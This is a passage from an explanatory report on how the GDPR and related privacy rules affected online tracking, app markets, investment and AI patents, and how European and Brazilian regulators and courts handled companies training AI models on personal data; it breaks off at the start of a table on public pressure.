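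Weak enforcement is a more likely explanation. Websites in countries where firms saw the regulator as less strict were more likely to bring vendors back, and to do so sooner. They may have cut vendors in May 2018 because they feared large fines, then brought them back when regulators imposed few. Sites with a larger share of EU users also cut fewer vendors initially. Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, a site with few European users risked a large fine for little benefit if it tracked them.

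The number of trackers per publisher suggests a more durable change. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026) estimate that the law removed about four trackers per publisher, a 14.8% reduction compared with the control group, which implies that publishers would otherwise have had about 27 each. The law most reduced trackers that collect and share personal data. It had little effect on advertising trackers and only slightly reduced those that measure how people use a site.

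Both results can be right. An average over the whole period after May 2018 can show a reduction even if many trackers later came back, and a site can return to its old number of vendors while using less invasive ones. Neither result suggests that the GDPR permanently ended online tracking.

For cloud storage, however, the gap between European and American firms widened in the second year. A plausible reason is that stored data remains a burden even when the regulator does nothing, because the firm has to secure it, search it when a customer asks for a copy, and explain itself if somebody steals it. Restoring an advertising tracker, by contrast, takes little effort and brings in money immediately.

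### California's weaker rule

The California Consumer Privacy Act likely had a smaller effect than the GDPR because it relies on opt-outs. Aridor and colleagues point out that it also lets companies offer people explicit incentives to share their data, whereas the GDPR forbids companies from treating people worse for refusing.

The cloud records are a poor test of this. California's law applied to some of the American firms used for comparison, and the pandemic began soon after the law took effect, so Demirer and colleagues ended their main analysis in March 2020. When they added later months, the gap between European and American firms began to level off in late 2020 and early 2021. European firms may have finished adjusting by then, or American firms may have started to cut their own data because of California's law. The pandemic could also have changed how both groups used the cloud.

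The number of Californians who opt out probably depends on how easy companies make it. Opt-out rates for earlier American systems ranged from 0.23% of ad impressions for the AdChoices icon to 21% for the old switch in the iPhone's settings. A right that people have to use with one company at a time is more like the icon than the switch, so a rate in the low single digits would not be surprising. That would leave companies with nearly all of their data.

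### Which uses of data shrank

Firms cut back most on the uses of data they could most easily do without. European firms stored about a quarter less data than they would have without the GDPR, and processed about 15% less. Websites and their partners could no longer observe perhaps a tenth of their visitors' activity, though some of those visitors had already been using cookie blockers. Publishers removed some of the trackers that passed personal data to other companies.

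Advertising, which made money from the same data, changed much less. Websites kept most advertising trackers and soon brought back many of the vendors they had dropped, and the travel firm could still predict who would buy a ticket. Revenue and the likelihood that a regulator would intervene seem to have mattered more than public dislike in determining which uses of data survived.

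## Who bore the cost of the GDPR, and did it slow innovation?

When websites dropped some of their outside vendors in May 2018, they tended to keep the biggest. If privacy laws regularly lead to this, they could increase large companies' market share and discourage new firms. Economists have looked for both effects among web vendors, phone apps, start-ups and inventors.

### Why a privacy law can favor large firms

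Some compliance costs depend little on a company's size. Almost any firm has to find out what personal data it holds and write privacy notices, and many need a data-protection officer. Johnson cites a survey in which 74% of small and mid-sized organizations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance, and an IAPP forecast that Fortune 500 companies would spend $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. Spending $100,000 would take 10% of annual revenue at a firm with revenue of $1 million, while $16 million would take 0.08% at a firm with $20 billion. The survey came from DataGrail, which sells privacy software and benefits if compliance looks expensive, but the true costs would have to be far lower to close that gap.

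Large firms may also get consent more easily, because people are more willing to agree when they recognize the company. Goldberg and colleagues found indirect evidence that smaller websites had lower consent rates.

A third advantage comes from first-party data. Suppose a start-up recommends hotels using browsing data from other websites. It depends on those sites to obtain valid consent, and each of them takes a legal risk by sharing the data. Google can learn from searches on its own site that someone is planning a trip. It still needs a legal basis, but it doesn't need another company to share data. Having many users of one's own therefore becomes more valuable when a law makes sharing data riskier.

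### Websites kept the biggest vendors

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited 27,000 websites through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France, and measured concentration among the sites' vendors. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated.

A standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large vendor serves 500 websites and ten small ones serve 50 each. The measure is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275. If the large vendor then drops to 470 sites and each small one to 38, the total falls by 15%, but the large vendor's market share rises from 50% to about 55%, and the measure rises 18% to about 0.326.

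Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Concentration rose no more on sites that asked users for consent than on sites that didn't, so websites' choices, rather than users', seem to have caused the increase. This supports the idea that businesses prefer large partners when sharing data becomes risky. The comparison doesn't suggest that users consented more readily to familiar companies, but few sites displayed their vendors' names prominently enough to test that.

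By the end of 2018, overall market concentration and the number of vendors had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, which regulators criticized most, sites still used 6% fewer vendors and the market was 6.3% more concentrated. The later figures are less certain than the early ones because the researchers had no unaffected group of websites to show how the market would have grown without the GDPR.

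The evidence for the short-run result is strong. Three quarters of the initial drop happened within two days of the deadline, and Peukert and colleagues also found rising concentration and a dominant role for Google, using separate data collected from the United States. The pattern recurred around April 2021, when the French regulator set its own deadline for websites to comply. The Marketing Science Institute, which has corporate members, helped fund the work by Johnson and colleagues, but this is less of a concern because other data support their findings. Johnson and colleagues could not observe prices, so their study does not show that the remaining vendors raised them.

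### Did the GDPR kill a third of Android apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most dramatic estimate of lost innovation. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. The store lost roughly a third of its apps over about a year. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect.

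Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the same time. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first big removal in ten years. Janßen and colleagues had considered other changes in Google's policies but not this one. The table compares how well the two explanations fit what happened.

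| Observation | The GDPR | Google's clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| More than 116,000 apps vanished in one day in late March 2018 | Poor fit, eight weeks before the deadline | Good fit |
| Apple's store had no similar sudden drop | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Apps from EU developers left at about the same rate as apps from six other countries | Fits only if the law affected developers worldwide | Good fit |
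| Apps asking for sensitive data left more often (29.7% against 15.6% within a quarter) | Good fit | Possible, since Google also removed apps that lacked a privacy policy |
| New launches fell by about half in Apple's store too | Good fit | Poor fit |

Google's clean-up of its app store probably caused much of the exit of apps from that store. The fall in app launches is better evidence against the GDPR, because launches also fell in Apple's store, where Google couldn't have caused the decline. But launches started falling in both stores in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or a market that already had millions of apps may have had less room for new ones.

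The GDPR kept some apps off the market. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures leave out developers who had quit altogether, and they don't measure the share of all apps lost.

The apps that disappeared had little effect on users, since they accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. The apps that were never launched could matter more, because it is hard to predict which apps will become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as launches overall, so some of the missing apps would have attracted users.

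Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower launch rate would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the benefit people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. In their model, this benefit is roughly proportional to

N^(1 − σ)

where N is the number of apps and σ measures how easily one app can replace another, from 0 for not especially well to 1 for perfectly. They estimate σ at 0.36. If 47.2% of apps are missing, the benefit falls to about

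0.528^0.64 ≈ 0.66

of its former level, a loss of about a third. If apps were perfect substitutes, there would be no loss.

The 32% figure rests on the assumptions that the GDPR caused the whole fall in launches and that this fall is permanent. It also depends on an estimate of σ based on the fall in the number of apps around May 2018. If Google was removing clones and abandoned apps then, that fall is weak evidence of how much people would miss a good app. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what the law cost users, even if the survey shows that there was some cost.

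*Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* reports a more favorable effect. It compares the most popular apps in Apple's stores around the world over 26 months from 2017 to 2019. In EU countries, apps from outside the EU gained places on the charts after the GDPR, at the expense of European ones. European apps did no worse on charts outside the EU, which suggests that compliance costs had not made them worse. The average publisher on the EU charts did not become larger, which suggests that the law had not driven out small firms.

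The gains were largest for free apps, for types of app that need a lot of data, and in countries where people are most sensitive about privacy. The researchers conclude that the GDPR reassured people about using unfamiliar foreign apps. Chart positions can't show whether total app use rose, because one app can rise only if another falls. But if a privacy law makes people more willing to try products, counting only the apps that disappeared will exaggerate its harm.

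### Fewer American investors

Start-ups must persuade investors they can make money before they have much to show, so uncertainty about a new law can hurt them even if compliance turns out to be cheap. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares venture-capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. The effect was largest for new ventures, ventures that relied on data and those that sold to consumers.

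That study covers less than a year after the deadline. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), extends the data to the end of 2019 and looks at where the investors came from. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. For deals by European investors, PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports estimates of −13% and −4.5%. Neither was statistically significant, so these estimates don't establish whether European investors pulled back too.

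American involvement fell by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but the drop had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019. Americans also increasingly joined deals led by European investors. This kept some money coming, but a lead investor usually chooses the company and helps guide it. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) stress Americans' loss of that role.

Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. Suppose each has 100 deals a month and investors shift 10 from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America 110, so Europe has 18% fewer deals than America although it lost only 10% of its own. The United States also cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in January 2018, which may have made American companies more attractive to investors. But a tax cut would not obviously favor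 companies that use data, and in Europe those companies lost the most.

Even if the GDPR caused the whole American pullback, it explains little of Europe's shortage of venture capital. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. In the EU's economy of roughly $15 trillion, that gap is about $75 billion a year, and the $1.6 billion pullback is about 2% of it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work PPC Land summarizes, puts more weight on fragmented markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and the difficulty of attracting foreign talent.

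### Profits and innovation in established firms

The effects on established firms look smaller. According to Johnson, Koski and Valmari studied nearly 267,000 European and American firms and found no statistically significant change in profit margins overall. In data-intensive industries, such as banking and communications, European firms' margins fell by 1.9%. The study ended in 2018, so it captured the cost of preparing for the law better than any later adjustment.

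Blind, Niebel and Rammer found that 35% of German firms in a 2018 survey thought data-protection rules hampered their innovation, while 4.7% thought the rules helped. Larger firms were more likely to report an effect of either kind. This gives some reason to doubt that small firms carried most of the burden, though large firms may have more projects that the rules could affect. The researchers also found a shift from radical innovations toward smaller improvements.

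Other results suggest that the GDPR encouraged some innovation. Chen, Frey and Presidente estimated that patenting by IT service firms rose by 30%, though the estimate is imprecise. The law also created a market for tools that help firms comply, and websites' use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled in 2018. These tools are real innovations, but a consent banner built only because the law requires it is also partly a cost of the law, even if its maker counts it as a new product.

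### AI patents

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, looked for an effect of the GDPR on AI itself. They counted about 560,000 AI patents from the US patent office across 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. About half of the countries were in the EU. They left out countries such as Japan and Israel, which have similarly strict privacy laws.

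They report that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than they would have if they had kept pace with the other countries. Like Demirer and colleagues, they treated a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The exact figure is

e^(−0.108) − 1 ≈ −10.2%

so a country that would have had 1,000 patents had about 900. The shortcut does little harm here, but elsewhere in the paper it produces a fall of 103%, which is impossible. The correct figure there is 64%.

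The timing is a bigger problem. Yoon and colleagues date the effect from 2011, when EU officials revived the plan to reform data protection, because inventors might have reacted before the law applied. But the European Commission did not publish its draft until January 2012, and the final law came more than four years later. Europe was also in a debt crisis in 2011, and AI research soon boomed, especially in America and China. The researchers adjust for economic growth and research spending, and their result holds when they leave out the countries with the most patents.

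The result also holds with a start date of 2016 or 2018 for the effect, but this offers only limited reassurance. If a gap opened in 2011 for any reason, EU countries would also look worse after 2016 than before.

Counting patents also treats minor improvements and breakthroughs as equal, as the researchers acknowledge. It misses methods that companies keep secret or publish without patenting, and inventions patented only in Europe. A country's total can fall because a company moved a research team abroad, even if the team invents as much as before. Yoon and colleagues got similar results when they counted AI publications and AI companies instead, which makes it less likely that Europeans only changed their patenting habits. The study is reasonable evidence that Europe fell behind in AI after 2011, but weak evidence that the GDPR was the reason.

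### What the losses leave out

The benefits of privacy are harder to count than lost deals and missing apps. Johnson describes one attempt to value those benefits, in which Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish students, before the GDPR took effect, what they would pay for four of its rights. The total came to €6.50 per person per month. For 450 million people, that would be about €35 billion a year. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the law added about half as much, €18.1 billion, to annual costs in three industries.

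The comparison shows that the benefits could plausibly be as large as the costs, so a fall in investment or app launches is not enough to tell whether people are better off. It doesn't prove that the law was worth it. Students are not typical of the population, people's valuations of privacy change a great deal with the wording of the question, and the cost figure leaves out products that firms never developed.

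There is less evidence that people noticed an improvement. Norwegian students surveyed each year from 2018 to 2020 did not feel more in control of their data. New Android apps became somewhat less intrusive. About 50% of apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, compared with 44% launched afterward. Part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

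### Less activity, or the same activity in larger firms?

The GDPR seems to have both reduced activity and shifted some of it between firms. Websites shared data with fewer vendors, and the largest vendors got a bigger share of what remained. European firms of all sizes reduced their cloud storage relative to American firms, so large firms did not simply take over the data that small ones gave up. The fall in start-up funding probably also reduced activity in Europe, although some of the money may have gone to start-ups elsewhere.

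It is harder to show that activity moved toward firms with many direct users. Google and Facebook are two such firms, but the vendor study measured the services they provide to other websites. Those sites may have kept using the services because of the firms' data, because the tools worked better or because they seemed legally safer. Apple's tracking prompt provides clearer evidence, since sellers responded by moving some of their advertising to Google, which has plenty of first-party data.

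Dealing directly with users was also not enough to give a firm an advantage, since consumer start-ups lost more funding than start-ups that sell to businesses. The advantage seems to belong to firms that already have many users when the rules change, because a newcomer must attract users and pay for compliance at the same time.

### How far this applies to AI laboratories

Most of this evidence ends in 2018 or 2019, before ChatGPT, and much of it comes from advertising, where passing personal data between companies was central to the business. An AI laboratory can collect training text from public websites without buying browsing history or relying on Google or Facebook for data, though it still has to consider whether the scraping is legal.

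Compliance costs also matter less to the largest AI companies. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford a large legal team, but the same legal work may be a serious expense for a start-up that adapts an existing model for doctors or schools. The GDPR's compliance costs are therefore more likely to reduce the number of small AI companies than to stop the largest ones. Bessen and colleagues, whose survey Johnson cites, found that AI start-ups had created new positions, moved resources and deleted data because of the law.

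First-party data gives companies a limited advantage in training AI. Meta has social-media posts that its competitors can't easily get, and any company with a popular assistant has its own users' chats. But companies without such data can make up for much of it with text from other sources.

Personalization has no such substitute for the user's own data. Google already runs the calendar and email accounts of many people who might use its assistant, while a new competitor has to persuade each of them to connect or move their data. The GDPR gives people the right to take their data to another company, which could reduce Google's advantage, but the Polish students were not willing to pay anything for that right.

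## Has data-protection law stopped companies from training AI on personal data?

Data-protection law has delayed AI training on personal data and kept some data out of it, but it has not made any large AI company give up such training. The main disputes were in Italy, Ireland, Brazil and Germany between 2023 and 2025. In most of them, the company paused, changed its notices or its objection form, and then went ahead.

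### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

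The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. By then Europeans had a form for objecting to training. On 25 April OpenAI had also given users everywhere a setting that kept new chats out of training. The timing suggests the order hastened the setting, though OpenAI may have planned it anyway. The order did not undo any training, and Italians regained access to the same models as before.

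In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The breaches it found included OpenAI's failure to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began. Rome's civil court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

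The court decided only which regulator could act. A company with no establishment in the EU answers to every national authority. But OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognized it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks earlier. It argued that it could still punish breaches completed before 15 February, and it sent Ireland the files on those it considered ongoing. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case because it had not reached a final decision. Splitting the case would mean that a judge had to examine the breaches in detail to determine who could investigate them.

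In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the unresolved allegations. It also says companies can use their choice of European base, and the speed of getting it recognized, strategically. OpenAI's case supports this, since a change of establishment partway through the proceedings was enough to cancel the fine. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", although Italy's Garante also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025.

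### Meta waits eleven months in Europe and two in Brazil

Meta wanted to train its Llama models on what Europeans had posted on Facebook and Instagram. It told its lead regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), about the plan in March 2024 and told users in June, with training due to start on 26 June. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's account of the dispute, describes the emails to users as cryptic. Meta had put the objection form so deep in its settings that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. On 6 June the privacy group noyb announced complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta's new policy also covered non-public data. The DPC asked for a delay, and Meta postponed the training.

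Meta began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months late. During the delay, it limited its plan to adults' public content and their interactions with its AI features, promised to remove direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and improved its notices and objection form. Users did not have to give a reason for objecting, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). This went further than the GDPR requires. Meta also had to report to the DPC in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

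Meta lost very little data because of the delay. It could use everything that adults had posted publicly since they opened their accounts, so most of the posts it left alone in 2024 were still available in 2025. It lost the posts of people who objected, and any posts that people had deleted or made private. The delay also didn't stop Meta from releasing models. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, before the European training started.

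Meta paused in Britain at the same time, but announced in September 2024 that it would resume there. The EU took much longer, likely because the DPC wanted a position that regulators across Europe would accept. The text of the law can't explain the difference, because British law still closely follows the GDPR.

Brazil's data-protection law also resembles the GDPR, and its regulator, the ANPD, moved faster. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to immediately stop using Brazilians' posts for AI training or pay 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. It objected to Meta's legal basis, its vague notices, the difficulty of opting out and the use of children's data. Meta's advertising business earns $9,000 in about two seconds, so the daily fine is unlikely to be why the company complied. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps and to simplify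 the objection form, but Meta still could not use data from users under 18.

### X gives up some data, and LinkedIn asks first

X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models without the warning Meta had given, and many users learned of it from a viral post. On 8 August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order, and X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the data. The suspension covered personal data in public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024). On 4 September X made the commitment permanent and the case ended, according to a second DPC statement (2024).

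Of these cases, this one came nearest to a complete stop, but X's promise covered only posts it processed in those twelve weeks. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) gives the same dates for the data covered. The promise did not rule out training on Europeans' other posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a broader inquiry into how X used Europeans' posts for Grok. X had warned that it might be unable to offer its service in Europe if the regulator won, as Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reported. X gave way before a ruling, so nobody found out whether that was true.

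In 2024 LinkedIn started training AI on members' data in the United States and some other countries, but not in the EU. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn gave notice in March 2025 that it wanted to start training on European members' data in early November. The DPC reviewed LinkedIn's documents, identified several risks and made recommendations. LinkedIn started as planned on 3 November. It used profile details and public posts but not private messages, and let members opt out.

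The Data Protection Commission (DPC) never prohibited LinkedIn's training, and outsiders can't tell how much its review changed because the company's first draft is not public. In its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the regulator credits such talks with getting a number of companies to add safeguards before launching in the EU. Companies may also have asked for less than they wanted because they knew the DPC would review their plans.

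### The European regulators' opinion

On the day X's case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle the questions that Meta's plan had raised, on which national regulators disagreed. Hamburg's regulator, for instance, had argued that a language model contains no personal data. The EDPB answered on 17 December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

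The opinion first considers whether a trained model is anonymous, which matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data or that its answers would reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators must take account of every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. The standard is demanding, and Pesch lists studies in which researchers recovered training data from GPT-2, GPT-4, Claude and several versions of Llama, including people's contact information.

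The EDPB then accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, so a company need not always ask for consent. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. One example the EDPB gives is building a conversational assistant. The company must show that it could not reach its goal in a less intrusive way, and that the amount of personal data is proportionate. When the regulator weighs the company's interest against people's rights, it should consider whether the data was public, what relationship people had with the company, and whether they knew their data was online. If people's rights outweigh the company's interest, the company can change that result by adding safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires.

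The opinion rejected the simplest argument against Meta, that training on personal data always needs an opt-in, but it did not approve any company's training. Meta took a revised plan to the DPC, which asked for further changes and then chose not to prohibit the plan.

### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training before it began (case 15 UKl 2/25). The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

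It followed the three-part test. Meta's interest was economic, which is enough under EU case law. The interest was also specific, since Meta wanted to build an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and adapt to regional customs.

Meta's need for the data was harder to establish. The consumer association proposed that Meta use synthetic or anonymized data, or only people's conversations with its AI. Meta replied that nothing less intrusive would work as well, particularly for learning regional customs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the ruling, Meta credibly showed that it had examined synthetic data and found it inferior. Because the case was urgent, Meta only had to show that this was more likely than not. The court also refused to set conditions that no developer could meet, since the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible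 legal basis.

When the court weighed Meta's interest against its users' rights, it split their posts by date. It found that people who posted after 26 June 2024 had to expect that Meta might use their posts for AI, because Meta had announced its plan that month. Meta's subsequent withdrawal of the plan did not change this. The court found no such expectation for earlier posts, because for most of Facebook's history few people had known what training an AI model involved.

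Meta still won on the older posts, for two main reasons. The posts were already public and could be found with a search engine, so training on them added little to people's exposure. Users could also keep their posts out of training by objecting within about six weeks or by making the posts private. The court acknowledged that a model might memorize personal data and that removing it later would be difficult, but considered the risk to any one person small after Meta had removed direct identifiers.

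Neither option helps someone who appears in another person's photograph, because only the account holder can object or hide the picture. The court acknowledged this but found the harm too slight to outweigh Meta's interest.

Sensitive data was the weakest part of Meta's case. The GDPR generally forbids processing data on matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and legitimate interest is not an exception. The court was certain that Meta's training data included such information. One exception covers facts that people have plainly made public about themselves, but it does not cover what they post about a friend's illness. For such posts, the court applied the reasoning of a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice let search engines wait for a complaint from the person concerned before dealing with sensitive pages. Meta would likewise have to act only after a request from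 the friend. The judges were not entirely sure of this reasoning, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes, and they left open a referral to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

The association also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that restricts how very large platforms combine personal data across their services. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one unsorted dataset was not "combining", because Meta did not link the same person's accounts on the two services.

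The ruling is a weaker precedent than the headlines suggested. The judges reviewed the case quickly, relied largely on written statements from Meta, and could not consult the Court of Justice. They considered only public posts, although Meta also planned to train on conversations with its AI. Loschelder (2025), a Cologne law firm, notes that the ruling in the urgent proceedings is final, but that full proceedings could still end differently.

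In practice, the ruling settled whether Meta could train on Germans' data. Hamburg's regulator had been preparing a ban of at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the ruling and the need for a consistent European position. Meta started training that day.

### What the critics say, and later rulings

Pesch considers the court's reasoning on sensitive data untenable and the evidence thin. The judges gave weight to a one-page DPC press release, issued the night before the hearing, that cited no provision of the GDPR. They also relied on statements by a Meta manager that Pesch says lacked the form German law requires of sworn evidence. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had suggested postponing the training by two or three months and had said the plan clearly broke the Digital Markets Act. Judges are free to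 change their minds overnight, though. The two accounts agree, but one comes from the consumer association's side, and the court's three-page minutes do not record the discussion.

Pesch makes a stronger point about what the judges did not examine. The judgment never mentions Llama, which outside developers can use for their own purposes, including decisions about job applicants. The risk to people in the training data is hard to assess without considering how the model will be used. The court deliberately did not consider later misuse, reasoning that nobody could yet foresee it and that people could sue over it separately.

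Malta's data-protection regulator, the IDPC, questioned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* whether training was compatible with the reason people had shared their posts, and whether a company that takes all public content can claim to collect only what it needs.

Meta's defenders answer that the safeguards worked as intended. Freshfields (2025), a commercial law firm, finds the Cologne ruling convincing and points to the changes Meta made with the DPC. Pesch concedes that Meta gave users more control than its rivals had, because it announced its plans and offered a way to object.

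The scope of the objection is less clear. Hamburg's regulator told users in May 2025 that they could not object to Meta training on their chats with its AI. By September, according to Pesch, Meta's form let users object to this. On the same page, Meta warned that it might still train on information about a person who had objected if it appeared in other people's public posts.

A second German court neither confirmed nor contradicted the Cologne reasoning, because it dismissed the request before it as not urgent. In June 2025 SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to halt Meta's training, which was already under way. On 12 August the court ruled that SOMI had waited too long, since it had known of the plan since April. Pesch objects that in April there was no training to stop yet, and that Meta's description of its plans kept changing.

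The legal test gives little weight to what most users want. It depends on what people could reasonably expect and how badly the training might harm them, so a company improves its legal position by announcing its plan widely, even if the plan is unpopular. Two thirds of German users told noyb's pollsters that they opposed Meta's training, but they could hardly say they had not heard of it, and their opposition matters only if they fill in the form to object.

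### Draft rules for scraping

None of this settles how the law treats companies that copy text from other people's websites. The EDPB addressed them in draft guidelines adopted on 7 July 2026, but it has not yet adopted a final version. The draft does not cover a platform's use of its own users' posts, so it would not have applied to Meta's European training.

Before collecting data, a developer should define precisely what it is looking for and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping or that inherently hold certain kinds of personal data, as patient forums do. Afterward, it should filter out text that looks like personal data, such as strings of digits resembling phone numbers, and anonymize or pseudonymize the rest where feasible. To keep its data accurate, it should prefer reliable sources and record when it copied each page. It may not have to inform each person if that would be impossible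 or take disproportionate effort, but it must still be open about the scraping.

On sensitive data, the EDPB relies on the same search-engine ruling as the Cologne court, but more cautiously. It accepts that the ruling may help a developer who collects a little sensitive data by accident, but only if the developer has taken measures to avoid collecting it and to stop the model from repeating it. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The EDPB's position gives some support to the Cologne judges' most disputed argument.

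The guidelines will not be legally binding even when final, but courts take such documents seriously. The Rome court called an earlier EDPB opinion an authoritative guide rather than a primary source of law, and annulled a €15 million fine largely because of it.

### Why deleting data does not undo training

A company can delete a post from its servers in a moment, but not from a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters in a long series of small steps, each of which uses a batch of text:

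θ_new = θ_old − η · g(θ_old, batch)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, g is the direction in which the model's errors on that batch grow fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If someone's post is in the thousandth batch, it shifts the parameters slightly, and the program calculates every later step from the shifted values. Subtracting the thousandth step afterward would therefore not remove the post's influence on the later steps. The only certain way to remove it is to go back to the parameters from before that batch and train again without the post, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

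Developers can instead block certain outputs or use "unlearning" methods, which make a model less likely to reproduce particular information but do not guarantee that it is gone. Hamburg's regulator told users that an objection affects only future training. Meta assured the Cologne court that it would leave such data out of later training runs, so that the information would fade. How quickly it fades depends on how often Meta trains a new model from scratch instead of building on an old one.

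The EDPB's opinion says a regulator could order a company to destroy a model if that is proportionate and deleting part of the data isn't feasible. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators must judge case by case whether the company may go on using it. Another business that adopts the model should check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect its later use, so the developer could keep the model, although it might still have to pay a fine.

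American regulators have ordered a few companies to destroy models built with personal data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both cases were settlements, and neither company's main business was selling AI models. No authority is known to have ordered the destruction of a major general-purpose language model over personal data. Such an order would cost the company far more than the fines in these cases, and the regulator would have to justify it as proportionate even though each person's data had contributed almost nothing to the model.

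### How the cases ended

Some cases below fit more than one description. No regulator ordered LinkedIn to wait, so its delay is measured from when it began training AI on personal data in the United States.

| Result | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | X, posts processed for Grok from May to August 2024 | Permanent commitment, for that data only |
| Delayed and narrowed | Meta in the EU | Eleven months late, with direct identifiers removed and an easier way to object |
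| Delayed and narrowed | Meta in Brazil | Two-month halt, then clearer notices and no data from minors |
| Delayed | LinkedIn in the EU | Began in November 2025, over a year after the United States |
| Narrowed | OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT offline for four weeks, then new ways to refuse training |
| Merely fined | OpenAI in Italy, 2024 | €15 million, annulled in March 2026 |

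## When has public pressure changed the plans of companies or lawmakers?

Public complaints from customers have led some companies to change their plans for AI and personal data within days, without waiting for a regulator. A successful outcry affects many more people than an opt-out because it changes the terms for every user, including those who never noticed the problem. Lawmakers respond more slowly, and EU lawmakers have been moving toward looser rules for AI since 2025.

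### Companies that backed down

| Case | Complaint | First change | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
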